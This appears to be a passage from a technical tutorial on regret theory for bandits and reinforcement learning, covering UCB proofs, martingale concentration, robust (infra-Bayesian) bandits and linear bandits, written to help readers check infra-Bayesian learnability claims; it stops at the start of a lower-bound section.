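# Regret theory for checking infra-Bayesian learnability claims: bandits, reinforcement learning and what a reader needs

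## Regret, learnability and the claims to be checked

Infra-Bayesianism is a mathematical theory of learning agents that Vanessa Kosoy, Alexander Appel and others have developed. An ordinary Bayesian agent starts with a list of complete descriptions of the world, each of which gives a probability to everything the agent might observe. An infra-Bayesian agent starts with partial descriptions, which specify some regularities and leave the rest open, and it prepares for the worst behaviour that a description allows. According to the theory's main results, an agent that does not know which description is correct can eventually learn to do about as well as one that does. The proofs draw on bandit theory and reinforcement-learning theory, which address the same question for ordinary probabilistic models. The main concept they borrow is regret, the amount by which an agent's total reward falls short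 of a benchmark.

### Levers, policies and environments

The tutorial *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* (2025) uses the example of a bird choosing among three levers. At each time step the bird steps on one lever, and seeds may fall from a feeder. A hidden mechanism releases the seeds with a fixed probability for each lever. The lever chosen at step t is the *action* $a_t$, and whether seeds fall is the *observation* $o_t$. The *reward* $r_t$ is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the action and observation in a way the agent knows, here 1 for seeds and 0 for none. The tutorial uses losses, equal to 1 minus these rewards, which gives the same regret. The *history* is the record of all actions and observations so far.

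An *environment* μ is a rule that takes a history and an action and returns a probability for each possible next observation. A *policy* π is a rule that takes a history and returns the next action, possibly at random. If the levers release seeds with probabilities 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, those three numbers completely determine the bird's environment. "Always step on Lever 3" is a poor policy. A better one is "Try each lever in turn until each has had 20 trials, then stay with the one that released seeds most often." This policy shows the tradeoff in every problem of this kind, because the bird gets fewer seeds while it tries the worse levers, but if it skips those trials it may settle on the wrong lever for life.

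Bandit theory is named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit", and calls the K available actions *arms*. In a *stochastic bandit*, such as the bird's environment, the chances depend only on the current action. The general definition is much broader and includes, for example, the tutorial's lever that always gives a reward unless it was the last one visited, in which case it gives one with probability 0.5. The chances in an environment made of such levers depend on past actions, so no fixed triple of probabilities describes it.

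The *hypothesis class* H is the set of environments that the learner considers possible. For a bird that assumes the probabilities are fixed, H contains one environment for every triple $(p_1,p_2,p_3)$.

### What regret measures

Over a horizon of T rounds, the regret of a policy π in an environment μ is

$$\mathrm{Reg}_T(\pi,\mu)=\max_{\pi'}\mathbb E_{\mu,\pi'}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}r_t\Big]-\mathbb E_{\mu,\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}r_t\Big].$$

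Regret is the expected total reward of the best policy for μ minus that of π. In a stochastic bandit, the best policy always pulls the best arm, so the first term is T times that arm's expected reward.

Suppose T = 1000 and the probabilities are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. A bird that knows them earns 800 on average. "Always Lever 3" earns 200, so its regret is 600. A bird that tries each lever 20 times earns 30 on average over those 60 rounds, when it could have earned 48, so its regret from the trials is 18. In the unlikely case that Lever 2 looks better than Lever 1 in the trials, the bird loses another 0.3 a round on average over the remaining 940. The theory is usually about how regret grows with T. "Always Lever 3" loses 0.6 a round on average, so its regret grows in proportion to T. If a learner's regret grows more slowly than T, its average regret per round shrinks to zero as T grows.

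Infra-Bayesian texts often drop the horizon and let the agent live for ever with a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less. The total reward is then

$$U_\gamma=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{\,t-1}r_t ,\qquad \mathrm{Reg}_\gamma(\pi,\mu)=\max_{\pi'}\mathbb E_{\mu,\pi'}[U_\gamma]-\mathbb E_{\mu,\pi}[U_\gamma].$$

The factor 1 − γ keeps the total between 0 and 1, so discounted regret is already an average per round. The quantity 1/(1 − γ) corresponds to T, so γ = 0.999 gives a horizon of roughly a thousand rounds, and letting T grow becomes letting γ tend to 1. At γ = 0.999 the 60 trial rounds add about 0.017 to the bird's regret. "Always Lever 3" has a regret of 0.6 at every γ.

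Both formulas concern one environment, and a learner faces a whole class. There are two standard ways to get a single number out of it. *Worst-case regret*, which sources also call frequentist regret, takes the least favourable member:

$$\max_{\mu\in H}\mathrm{Reg}_T(\pi,\mu).$$

A bound on this number holds whichever environment in H turns out to be the real one. *Bayesian regret* instead takes a prior ζ, a set of weights over H that add up to 1, and averages:

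$$\mathrm{BReg}_\gamma(\pi,\zeta)=\sum_{\mu\in H}\zeta(\mu)\,\mathrm{Reg}_\gamma(\pi,\mu).$$

A bound on Bayesian regret limits the average regret across environments, weighted by the prior ζ. A policy is *Bayes-optimal* for ζ if it makes this average as small as possible or, equivalently, earns the most on average under the prior. Because no term in the sum is negative, the regret in any one environment is at most the Bayesian regret divided by that environment's weight. If the average is 0.001 and an environment has weight 0.01, the regret there can be as high as 0.1. If the weight is zero, the average places no limit on the regret there. This is why papers throughout this literature require the prior to be *non-dogmatic*, meaning that it gives every member of the class a weight above zero.

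A class H is *learnable* if some family of policies, one policy $\pi_\gamma$ for each γ, satisfies

$$\lim_{\gamma\to 1}\mathrm{Reg}_\gamma(\pi_\gamma,\mu)=0\quad\text{for every }\mu\in H.$$

That is, an agent that cares enough about the future does nearly as well, in every environment in H, as if it had known the environment from the start. The policy has to change with γ because a bird that always stops after 20 trials per lever has a small, fixed chance of settling on the wrong one, so a small regret remains however long it lives. A more patient bird should test for longer. Some classes are not learnable because they contain *traps*, situations that cause a loss no later action can undo.

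"Learnable" has a weaker meaning in the definition above than in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025). Under the definition above, regret per round can vanish at any speed, and may take far longer to do so for some members of the class than for others. In the paper, one algorithm must keep the worst-case regret over the whole class below a constant times $T^p$, for some exponent $p < 1$. Regret that grows like $T/\ln T$ meets the first definition, because regret per round still goes to zero, but not the second, because $T/\ln T$ eventually exceeds any constant times $T^p$.

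### Realizability and the learning-theoretic agenda

Every guarantee so far assumes that the agent's environment is a member of H. A problem that meets this condition is *realizable*. The bird can do badly when the condition fails. For example, the bird with 20 trials per lever might face three levers, each certain to give seeds unless it was the last one visited, in which case it gives them half the time. While the bird goes round the levers in turn, it gets seeds on every trial. It then settles on one lever, and from the next round on it gets seeds only half the time. Over 1000 rounds it gets seeds about 470 fewer times than a bird that kept switching levers. Its low regret on stochastic bandits does not guarantee low regret here, because this environment is not a stochastic bandit.

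The wish to do without realizability comes from the "learning-theoretic agenda", a research programme that Kosoy set out in 2018 and restated in 2023. It aims to develop a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents for use in AI alignment, the problem of building AI systems that pursue the goals people intend (Kosoy, 2023, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*). Kosoy compares the role of such a theory to that of proofs in cryptography. A proof that a design is safe does not make its safety certain, but it reduces the question to whether the model's assumptions hold. The assumptions therefore deserve at least as much scrutiny as the proofs.

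The agenda starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent, which puts a prior over all computable environments, favours the simple ones and maximises expected reward. AIXI is Bayes-optimal by definition, but Kosoy objects that this gives no assurance about any particular environment and asks for frequentist guarantees instead, for three reasons. First, an agent has learned a fact when it behaves optimally given that fact, so learning which hypothesis is true means converging to the best behaviour for the true one, and regret measures the gap from that behaviour. A regret bound also gives the amount of data the learning takes, which matters if, for example, an AI system must learn human values within a practical time. Second, there is only one universe to act in, and a good average over many imagined universes gives no obvious reason to expect success in this one. Third, evolution selected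 people for gathering berries and running away from lions, yet they turned out to be able to write code and design rockets. Kosoy takes this as a hint that some guarantee beyond the average underlies intelligence, but it is only a hint, and the case for frequentist guarantees depends mostly on the first argument.

Realizability then becomes hard to justify, for two reasons. First, a learner can only use hypotheses it has the resources to compute, and Appel and Kosoy point out that the physical world requires far more computation than any agent inside it can perform. Second, the world may contain other agents. If Alice and Bob model each other exactly, Alice has to simulate Bob simulating Alice, without end. Game theorists call this the *grain of truth* problem, and *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gives the version that matters for regret. Suppose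 Alice and Bob each assume that the other's strategy lies in a class H. A strategy with low regret against everything in H need not itself belong to H. If Bob needs a strategy outside H to do well, Alice's assumption about him is false.

Learning theory already handles false hypothesis classes with *agnostic* guarantees, which assume nothing about the environment and ensure only that the learner does nearly as well as the best strategy on some fixed list. Kosoy and Pathak report that agnostic reinforcement learning usually needs an unmanageable amount of data, while agnostic bandit learning is feasible for short lists of strategies. In bandits, regret grows with the square root of the length of the list, and there are impossibility results for infinite lists. Infra-Bayesianism instead keeps the assumption that some hypothesis in the class is true, but requires a hypothesis to get less right.

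### Robust models and robust regret

The basic object is the *credal set*, a closed convex set of probability distributions. Closed means that the set includes its boundary, and convex means that it includes every mixture of its members. If a lever either gives seeds or doesn't, a distribution is a single number, the probability of seeds, and a credal set is an interval such as [0.3, 1]. Unlike a prior over that range, the interval gives no weights to the values in it. The probability can be anywhere in the interval and can change from one pull to the next.

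Kosoy (2024), in the thesis *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, motivates the idea with Daniel Ellsberg's puzzle. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. People usually put a lower price on a $100 bet on the second urn, whichever colour the bet is on. No single prior can produce that pattern, because a prior makes the prices of the red bet and the black bet add up to 100, so they cannot both be under 50. The credal set [0.5 − t, 0.5 + t] for the probability of red can produce it if the agent values each bet at its worst-case expected payoff, which is 100(0.5 − t) for both colours. Restricting attention to closed convex sets loses no generality under this rule, because a set of distributions and its closed convex hull always have the same worst case.

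A *robust model* M assigns a credal set M(a) to every action a. An environment θ is *consistent* with M, written θ ⊨ M, if after every history and for every action the distribution it returns lies in M(a). Within M(a), the distribution may vary in any way from round to round and may depend on everything the agent has done. This is usually described as an adversary, *nature*, picking from the credal set each round, though Kosoy regards the adversary mainly as a metaphor for whatever in the source of the data is too hard to model.

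The worst-case expected reward of an action, and the *maximin value* of the model, are

$$f^M(a)=\min_{P\in M(a)}\mathbb E_{o\sim P}[r(a,o)],\qquad V_M=\max_a f^M(a).$$

$V_M$ is the most that an agent who knows M can guarantee per round. *Robust regret* uses it as the benchmark:

$$\mathrm{Reg}_T(\pi,M)=\max_{\theta\,\models\, M}\Big(T\,V_M-\mathbb E_{\theta,\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}r_t\Big]\Big).$$

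So: the guaranteed amount over T rounds, minus what π earns against the nastiest environment that M allows.

In the lever example, suppose M gives Lever 1 the probability interval [0.6, 0.7], Lever 2 the interval [0.3, 1] and Lever 3 the single value 0.5. The worst cases are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.5, so $V_M$ = 0.6, and a bird that stays on Lever 1 has no robust regret. Now suppose the real probabilities are 0.7, 0.9 and 0.5, which are consistent with M. Over 1000 rounds, the bird collects 700 seeds on average from Lever 1, 100 more than the benchmark, but it would have collected 900 from Lever 2. Its ordinary regret is 200, and robust regret with respect to M does not include this shortfall.

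This loss comes from the weaker assumption, but it is not always so large. Let the class also contain a model M′ that gives Lever 2 the interval [0.85, 0.95] and the other levers [0, 1]. The real environment is consistent with M′ too, and $V_{M'}$ = 0.85, so a learner with low regret on both models must now earn about 850. Appel and Kosoy state that, in general, low robust regret across a class means an average reward close to, or above, the highest maximin value among all the models that are true of the environment. The guarantee therefore depends on how precise the true models in the class are. For example, take the levers that are certain to give a reward unless they were the last one visited. The model "every lever gives a reward with probability between 0.5 and 1" is true of them, but its maximin value is only 0.5, and the bird earns that much without ever discovering that it should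 alternate. A reduced form of realizability is still needed, since the bound has no content unless at least one model in the class is true of the environment.

If every credal set has exactly one member, $M(a)=\{P_a\}$, all of this collapses into the ordinary theory. Only one environment is consistent with M, the one that always returns $P_a$. The minimum in $f^M(a)$ then runs over a single distribution, so $f^M(a)$ is the plain expected reward of a, and $V_M$ is the expected reward of the best arm. The maximum over θ runs over a single environment. What remains is

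$$\mathrm{Reg}_T(\pi,M)=T\max_a\mathbb E_{o\sim P_a}[r(a,o)]-\mathbb E_{M,\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}r_t\Big],$$

the regret of a stochastic bandit. A reader can use this as a test of any infra-Bayesian theorem: with one-member sets it must agree with what bandit theory already knows.

For agents with an endless life the discounted form is

$$\mathrm{Reg}_\gamma(\pi,M)=\max_{\pi'}\min_{\theta\models M}\mathbb E_{\theta,\pi'}[U_\gamma]-\min_{\theta\models M}\mathbb E_{\theta,\pi}[U_\gamma],$$

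and learnability carries over word for word, with robust models in place of environments. The vocabulary has shifted over the years. Older texts write "belief function" or "law" for a robust model, "imprecise bandit" for a robust bandit (a bandit whose arms carry credal sets) and "Murphy" for nature. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, which opens the original series of posts, now carries a note that its notation is obsolete and that newcomers should start elsewhere.

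### Four claims

Four results carry most of what the theory promises about learning.

(a) If a countable class is learnable, meaning that some family of policies learns it, then the Bayes-optimal policies for any non-dogmatic prior learn it too. The 2025 tutorial proves this for environments. Matolcsi (2023), in *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, states it for environments and robust models, and notes that the same proof works for both. In the robust case, the Bayes-optimal policy is the one with the best prior-weighted average of worst-case rewards. The result gives no learning rate, and Matolcsi adds that Bayes-optimal policies are usually intractable to compute.

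(b) Robust bandits with finitely many arms are always learnable, and linear robust bandits have regret of order √T. Matolcsi shows the first statement with a policy that plays the arm with the best average so far and tries the others more and more rarely. The linear statement covers infinitely many arms, under conditions. In Kosoy and Pathak's version, each hypothesis is a set of linear equations relating the expected outcome to the arm, and the solutions of those equations must not be tangent, or nearly tangent, to the set of possible outcomes. The upper bound then grows like √T up to logarithmic factors, and a lower bound matches it. Kosoy's thesis reports that hypotheses in the form of an inequality on the expected reward often have poor regret bounds. The bird's intervals are inequalities, so the finite-arm claim covers them but the linear one does not.

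(c) A class is learnable in Appel and Kosoy's stronger sense if some algorithm has regret of order $T^q$ for some q below 1. Whether such an algorithm exists depends on a robust version of the decision-estimation coefficient (DEC), which measures how much regret a learner must accept per unit of information about the true model, given a tolerance ε. If the robust DEC shrinks at least as fast as some positive power of ε as ε goes to 0, such an algorithm exists, provided the true model can also be estimated with accumulated errors that grow no faster than some power of T below 1. Short summaries tend to omit this estimation condition. If the robust DEC shrinks more slowly than every positive power of ε, no such algorithm exists.

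(d) Every class of finite-state communicating infra-POMDPs is learnable. An infra-POMDP is a robust model with memory. The world is in one of several hidden states, the agent sees only some function of the state, and each state and action come with a credal set from which nature picks the distribution of the next state. "Communicating" means that for any two states the agent has a policy that is certain to get from one to the other, whatever nature picks from the credal sets. This claim is the broadest of the four and the only one that could fully cover levers with a memory. It is also the hardest to check from the source, because Matolcsi credits the theorem to Kosoy and gives no proof.

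## The upper confidence bound algorithm: a regret proof from start to finish

All four claims concern regret, and the stochastic bandit with K arms is the easiest setting in which to follow a regret bound from its assumptions to a number. The *upper confidence bound algorithm* (UCB) gives each arm a score, the highest expected reward that the data so far make plausible, and pulls the arm with the highest score. Kosoy based IUCB, an algorithm for robust bandits, on UCB, so it matters which of UCB's assumptions still hold when arms have credal sets.

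Let $\mu_i$ be the expected reward of arm i and $\mu^*$ the largest of these. The *gap* $\Delta_i=\mu^*-\mu_i$ is the expected reward lost by pulling arm i once instead of a best arm. For the bird with seed probabilities 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, the gaps are 0, 0.3 and 0.6. $N_i(t)$ is the number of times the learner pulls arm i in the first t rounds.

### From Hoeffding's inequality to a score

Let $X_1,\dots,X_n$ be independent rewards in [0,1] with mean μ, and let $\hat\mu$ be their average. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the average strays:

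$$\Pr(\hat\mu\ge\mu+\varepsilon)\le e^{-2n\varepsilon^2},\qquad \Pr(\hat\mu\le\mu-\varepsilon)\le e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

The proof is short, and it shows exactly where independence matters. By Markov's inequality, the chance that a non-negative quantity reaches some level is at most its mean divided by that level. Apply this to $e^{\lambda\sum_s(X_s-\mu)}$ for some λ > 0:

$$\Pr(\hat\mu\ge\mu+\varepsilon)\le e^{-\lambda n\varepsilon}\,\mathbb E\Big[\prod_{s=1}^n e^{\lambda(X_s-\mu)}\Big]=e^{-\lambda n\varepsilon}\prod_{s=1}^n\mathbb E\big[e^{\lambda(X_s-\mu)}\big]\le e^{-\lambda n\varepsilon+n\lambda^2/8}.$$

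The middle equality requires independence. The last step uses Hoeffding's lemma, which holds for any random variable with mean zero and a range of length 1. Choosing λ = 4ε gives the exponent −2nε².

If the failure probability is to be $1/T^2$, then ε must be $\sqrt{\ln T/n}$. At T = 1,000 this radius is about 0.59 after 20 pulls, 0.26 after 100 and 0.12 after 500. UCB pulls every arm once and from then on pulls the arm with the largest score

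$$\mathrm{UCB}_i=\hat\mu_i+\sqrt{\frac{\ln T}{N_i}}.$$

An arm can score highly because it has paid well or because the learner has hardly tried it.

Hoeffding's inequality doesn't apply directly here, because it is about a fixed number n of rewards, whereas $N_i$ is random and depends on the rewards themselves. Suppose a lever gives seeds half the time, and the bird pulls it twice and then a third time only if the first two pulls gave nothing. The final average has an expected value of about 0.54, although every pull has an expected value of 0.5. A more extreme example is an exercise in *Bandit Algorithms*, the standard textbook by Lattimore and Szepesvári, in which a learner keeps sampling until the average leaves its confidence interval. With normally distributed rewards, this eventually happens with probability 1, even though the interval was meant to fail with probability δ.

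The remedy is to ask for more. Imagine that nature writes out a list of T rewards for every arm before the first round, and that each pull of an arm reveals the next entry on its list. The average after s pulls is then the average of the first s entries, and s is an ordinary fixed number. Let G be the event that

$$|\hat\mu_{i,s}-\mu_i|\le\sqrt{\ln T/s}\qquad\text{for every arm } i\text{ and every } s\le T.$$

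There are $2KT$ inequalities, and each fails with probability at most $1/T^2$, so the probability that any of them fails is at most $2K/T$. If $G$ holds, the intervals are correct whenever the learner uses them.

### Bounding the pulls

Each pull of arm i costs $\Delta_i$ on average, so

$$\mathrm{Reg}_T=\sum_{i}\Delta_i\,\mathbb E[N_i(T)],$$

and it is enough to show that the learner rarely pulls bad arms. Suppose G holds and the learner pulls a suboptimal arm i that it has already pulled s times. The best arm's score is at least $\mu^*$, because G holds, and arm i's score is at least as high, because the learner chose it. Hence

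$$\mu^*\le\mathrm{UCB}_i=\hat\mu_{i,s}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln T}{s}}\le\mu_i+2\sqrt{\frac{\ln T}{s}}.$$

This means $\Delta_i\le2\sqrt{\ln T/s}$, or $s\le4\ln T/\Delta_i^2$. Counting the pull itself, the learner pulls arm i at most $4\ln T/\Delta_i^2+1$ times. If G fails, the learner could lose up to 1 in every round, but this happens with probability at most 2K/T and so adds at most 2K to the expected regret. Multiplying the pulls by the gaps gives the *gap-dependent bound*

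$$\mathrm{Reg}_T\le\sum_{i:\Delta_i>0}\frac{4\ln T}{\Delta_i}+3K.$$

For the bird at T = 1,000, the right-hand side is about 147. The bird that tries each lever 20 times and then commits loses fewer than 30 seeds in this environment, so the bound is far from tight. But committing does well here because the gaps happen to be large. If the best two levers differed by 0.05, 20 trials of each would hardly tell them apart. In an experiment that Lattimore and Szepesvári report, with two arms and 1,000 rounds, exploring first and then committing beat UCB by a small margin when they tuned the length of the exploration to the gap, which UCB does not need to know. Without that tuning, exploring first usually did not beat UCB.

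Dividing by $\Delta_i$ is awkward when a gap is tiny, since the bound then explodes although confusing two nearly equal arms costs almost nothing. To repair this, pick a threshold Δ. Arms with gaps below Δ cost at most TΔ altogether, and each of the others costs at most $4\ln T/\Delta$ plus the small terms. The sum $T\Delta+4K\ln T/\Delta$ is smallest at $\Delta=2\sqrt{K\ln T/T}$, which gives the *gap-free bound*

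$$\mathrm{Reg}_T\le4\sqrt{KT\ln T}+3K.$$

The bound holds for every stochastic bandit with rewards in [0,1], so it is a worst-case bound. With K = 10 and T = 1,000, its leading term is about 1,050. Regret over 1,000 rounds can't exceed 1,000, so the bound is uninformative. It drops below T at about 1,200 rounds. At T = 10,000 the leading term is about 3,840, or 0.38 a round, and at a million rounds it is about 0.05 a round.

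### Constants in the textbook and elsewhere

Lattimore and Szepesvári assume *1-subgaussian* rewards, whose tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance 1. Their Theorem 7.1 bounds regret by $3\sum_i\Delta_i+\sum_i16\ln T/\Delta_i$, and Theorem 7.2 bounds it by $8\sqrt{KT\ln T}+3\sum_i\Delta_i$. Rewards in [0,1] are ½-subgaussian, so doubling them meets the assumption. Doubling also doubles the gaps and the regret, so halving the resulting bounds turns both the 16 and the 8 into 4, as above. Their additive term is slightly better than 3K because, for each suboptimal arm i, they require only that the best arm's score never falls below its mean and that arm i's interval holds at one particular count.

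Other sources give different constants, mostly because they scale rewards differently. Kosoy uses rewards in [−1,1] and gives 8 and 16, which both convert to 4 for rewards in [0,1]. The thesis adds 3K where the textbook has $3\sum_i\Delta_i$. That step fails when gaps exceed 1, as they can on the [−1,1] scale, but no result here depends on the term. Brunskill (2026), *Lecture 10* of a Stanford course, follows the textbook proof for rewards in [0,1] but keeps the 16, which is valid but four times larger than necessary. The University of Wisconsin's *Stochastic bandits* slides give $24\sigma^2\ln T/\Delta_i$ and $\sigma\sqrt{96KT\ln T}$ for σ-subgaussian rewards. At σ = ½, the constants are about 6 and 4.9.

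Lattimore and Szepesvári also describe a variant of UCB that removes the logarithm from the gap-free bound. Little further improvement is possible, since no algorithm can beat order √(KT) on every such bandit.

### Rewards that depend on the past

The proof used independence twice, to write out the list of rewards in advance and to turn the mean of a product into a product of means. Neither step is justified if an arm's reward distribution can change with the history.

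A feeder might give half a portion of seeds on each pull until the bird has had a good run on the other levers, and from then on give a full portion or nothing with equal probability. The expected reward is 0.5 on every pull, whatever has happened before, but the distribution changes. If rewards can only be 0 or 1, the mean determines the distribution, so an example like this needs at least three possible rewards. Because the expected reward doesn't depend on the past, the term $D_t=r_t-\mu_{a_t}$ is a *martingale difference*, a random term whose expected value is zero given everything seen so far.

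Zero conditional mean is all that Hoeffding's proof really needs. Hoeffding's lemma applies to the last term given the past, so $\mathbb E[e^{\lambda D_n}\mid\text{past}]\le e^{\lambda^2/8}$, and this factor comes out of the product. The same step removes the term before it, and so on down to the first. The result is the *Azuma-Hoeffding inequality*. If each $D_s$ has mean zero given the past and lies, given the past, in an interval of length 1, then

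$$\Pr\Big(\sum_{s=1}^{n}D_s\ge n\varepsilon\Big)\le e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

We also replace the list of rewards with the sequence of differences from successive pulls of arm i. The learner decides whether to pull the arm using only past data, so each difference still has mean zero given the past. The event G is as likely as before, and the rest of the argument uses only averages and scores. Both regret bounds therefore hold with the same constants when only each arm's conditional mean is fixed. Lattimore and Szepesvári make the same observation for subgaussian rewards. Kosoy says the change makes the coefficients slightly worse. This happens with the common version of Azuma-Hoeffding for $|D_s|\le1$, whose exponent of $-n\varepsilon^2/2$ doubles the radius.

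*Online Least Squares Estimation with Self-Normalized Processes* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári, 2011) uses martingales to get confidence intervals whose width depends on δ and on how often the learner has pulled the arm, but not on T. With probability at least 1 − δ, the paper's version of UCB has regret below a constant that does not grow with T. This is consistent with the fact that the expected regret of any reasonable algorithm must grow at least like ln T, because with probability δ the regret can be as large as T. Setting δ = 1/T keeps that contribution to the expected regret small, but the bound then grows like ln T. A bound that holds with probability 1 − δ is a different claim from a bound on expected regret, so it helps to check which one a theorem makes.

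Kosoy treats the move from fixed distributions to fixed means as the natural starting point for credal sets. The thesis considers credal sets that contain every outcome distribution whose expected value lies in a given convex set. If the convex set is a single point, this is the bandit just described, where nature may choose any distribution with the right mean. If the convex set is larger, the mean can change, and an arm's average reward no longer estimates a fixed quantity. For example, lever 2, whose interval is [0.3, 1], could give an average reward of 0.9 for a thousand pulls and 0.3 from then on.

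One half of the interval survives, and it is enough to prove the finite-arm part of claim (b). Let arm 1 have the highest worst case, so that $f^M(1)=V_M$. Whatever nature does, each pull of arm 1 has a conditional mean of at least $V_M$. By Azuma-Hoeffding, with probability at least 1 − 1/T, its average after s pulls is at least $V_M-\sqrt{\ln T/s}$ for every s ≤ T. Its score then never falls below $V_M$, and neither does the score of any arm that the learner chooses over it. Now look at any arm i just before its last pull, when the learner has pulled it s times. Its score is at least $V_M$, so those s pulls earned at least $sV_M-\sqrt{s\ln T}$ in total. Adding up over the arms, and using $\sum_i\sqrt{N_i}\le\sqrt{KT}$,

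$$\mathrm{Reg}_T(\mathrm{UCB},M)\le\sqrt{KT\ln T}+K+1,$$

where K covers the last pull of each arm and 1 covers the chance of failure. So plain UCB has low robust regret on every robust bandit with finitely many arms, without estimating a single credal set. With one-member sets the formula bounds ordinary regret, and there it beats the textbook's constant of 4. For K = 10 and T = 1,000 it gives about 274, where the textbook bound was empty. The looseness was in the accounting, which paid for errors in both directions when only one of them costs anything. What this shortcut does not give is a logarithmic bound for robust bandits with large gaps, or anything at all when K is infinite.

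### Linear bandits

To handle infinitely many arms, a learner needs some way to learn about one arm from pulling another. In a *linear bandit* each arm is a vector x in D dimensions, and its expected reward is the inner product $\langle x,\theta^*\rangle$ with an unknown vector $\theta^*$. Suppose the arms have length at most 1 and $\theta^*$ has length at most S. After some pulls, the learner estimates $\theta^*$ by regularised least squares:

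$$V_t=\lambda I+\sum_{s<t}x_sx_s^{\top},\qquad\hat\theta_t=V_t^{-1}\sum_{s<t}r_sx_s.$$

The matrix $V_t$ records how much the learner has explored in each direction, and the constant λ > 0 keeps it invertible. The uncertainty about arm x is proportional to its *width* $\|x\|_{V_t^{-1}}=\sqrt{x^{\top}V_t^{-1}x}$. If the arms are K unit vectors at right angles, $V_t$ is diagonal with entries $\lambda+N_i$, and the width of arm i is $1/\sqrt{\lambda+N_i}$, which is the UCB radius up to a constant factor.

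In place of K intervals there is now one *confidence ellipsoid* around $\hat\theta_t$, the set of all θ with

$$\|\theta-\hat\theta_t\|_{V_t}\le\sqrt{\beta_t},\qquad\sqrt{\beta_t}=\sigma\sqrt{2\ln\tfrac1\delta+\ln\frac{\det V_t}{\lambda^D}}+\sqrt\lambda\,S.$$

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the confidence set contains $\theta^*$ in every round simultaneously, provided the noise is a σ-subgaussian martingale difference. The proof extends Hoeffding's trick to D dimensions. Let $Z_t$ be the sum of the past arms, each multiplied by the noise in its reward. For any fixed direction ν, removing one factor at a time, as before, shows that $\exp(\langle\nu,Z_t\rangle/\sigma-\frac12\sum_{s<t}\langle\nu,x_s\rangle^2)$ has mean at most 1. Averaging this quantity over a normally distributed ν gives an expression in $\|Z_t\|_{V_t^{-1}}$ and the determinant of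 $V_t$, and Markov's inequality then gives the result. *Direction-Aware Offline-to-Online Learning in Linear Contextual Bandits* (2026) still uses the same exponential.

The learner then acts optimistically. It picks the arm $x_t$ and the vector $\tilde\theta_t$ in the ellipsoid that together make $\langle x_t,\tilde\theta_t\rangle$ as large as possible. If $\theta^*$ is in the ellipsoid, this value is at least that of the best arm $x^*$, so the regret of the round satisfies

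$$\langle x^*-x_t,\theta^*\rangle\le\langle x_t,\tilde\theta_t-\theta^*\rangle\le2\sqrt{\beta_t}\,\|x_t\|_{V_t^{-1}}.$$

The factor 2 appears because $\tilde\theta_t$ and $\theta^*$ can lie on opposite sides of the centre. (It is missing from one line of the paper but returns in the next.) The best arm no longer appears on the right-hand side, which leaves only the learner's uncertainty about the arm it pulled. Pulling that arm reduces this uncertainty.

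What is left is to add up the widths. Pulling $x_t$ multiplies the determinant of $V_t$ by $1+\|x_t\|^2_{V_t^{-1}}$, so every round with a large width makes the determinant grow a lot. But the determinant after T rounds is at most $(\lambda+T/D)^D$. Taking logarithms gives the *elliptical potential lemma*:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\min\big(1,\|x_t\|^2_{V_t^{-1}}\big)\le2D\ln\Big(1+\frac{T}{\lambda D}\Big).$$

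A companion lemma bounds the number of rounds in which the learner pulls an arm it knows very little about, meaning one with squared width above 1. *A Unified Confidence Sequence for Generalized Linear Models, with Applications to Bandits* (2024) gives the bound as $\frac{2D}{\ln2}\ln(1+\frac{1}{\lambda\ln2})$ for arms of length at most 1, which does not depend on T. With D = 10 and λ = 0.01, there are at most 143 such rounds.

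By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the total regret is at most √T times the square root of the sum of squared per-round regrets. So, with probability at least 1 − δ and as long as $\beta_T\ge1$,

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\langle x^*-x_t,\theta^*\rangle\le\sqrt{8\,\beta_T\,T\,D\ln\Big(1+\frac{T}{\lambda D}\Big)}.$$

Since $\beta_T$ grows like D ln T, the whole bound is of order D√T ln T. The number of arms does not enter.

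Dani, Hayes and Kakade proved the first bound of this order in 2008, for an algorithm they called Confidence Ball. In Kosoy's statement of it, with rewards in [−1,1], expected regret is at most $D\sqrt{3072\,T(\ln T)^3}+2$. They also showed that no algorithm can do better than order $D\sqrt{T}$. Nature may choose any reward distribution with mean $\langle x,\theta^*\rangle$. The linear part of claim (b) generalises this theorem by replacing the fixed mean with a set of linear equations.

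Both bounds are D√T up to logarithms, but their constants differ. For D = 10, the 2008 bound becomes smaller than the trivial 2T only after about 640 million rounds, while the bound derived above, with λ = S = σ = 1 and δ = 1/T, does so after about 17,000. The algorithm can also be hard to run, because finding the optimistic pair is NP-hard in general. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues reduce the number of times the learner must solve that problem to order ln T by having it keep the same arm until the determinant has doubled.

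Optimism as a proof method extends well beyond bandits, and UCRL2 applies it to environments with states. Lattimore and Szepesvári describe two limits of optimism. It needs every action to reveal something about its own quality, and where that fails even sublinear regret is not guaranteed. It can also be inefficient when one action carries information about others, as in their linear bandit example, because an optimistic learner never pulls an arm it knows to be bad, even if that pull would reveal which of the remaining arms is best.

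## Why no algorithm can beat order √T

Every regret bound so far that covers all bandits at once grows at least as fast as √T, because evidence accumulates slowly. A learner needs about 1/Δ² pulls to tell apart two arms whose means differ by Δ. If Δ is near 1/√T, that takes all T rounds, so the learner may never find out which arm is better. Playing the worse arm throughout gives a regret of TΔ, which is about √T. The learner can detect a larger gap sooner, and a smaller gap adds less regret per round.

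A proof has to cover every possible policy, which it does by comparing two bandits that differ in one arm. A policy that does well on one of them rarely pulls that arm, so it gathers too little data to tell the two apart. Statisticians call this a *change-of-measure* argument, because it transfers a statement about probabilities in one bandit to the other.

### Measuring how alike two bandits look

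The *KL divergence* between two distributions P and Q is

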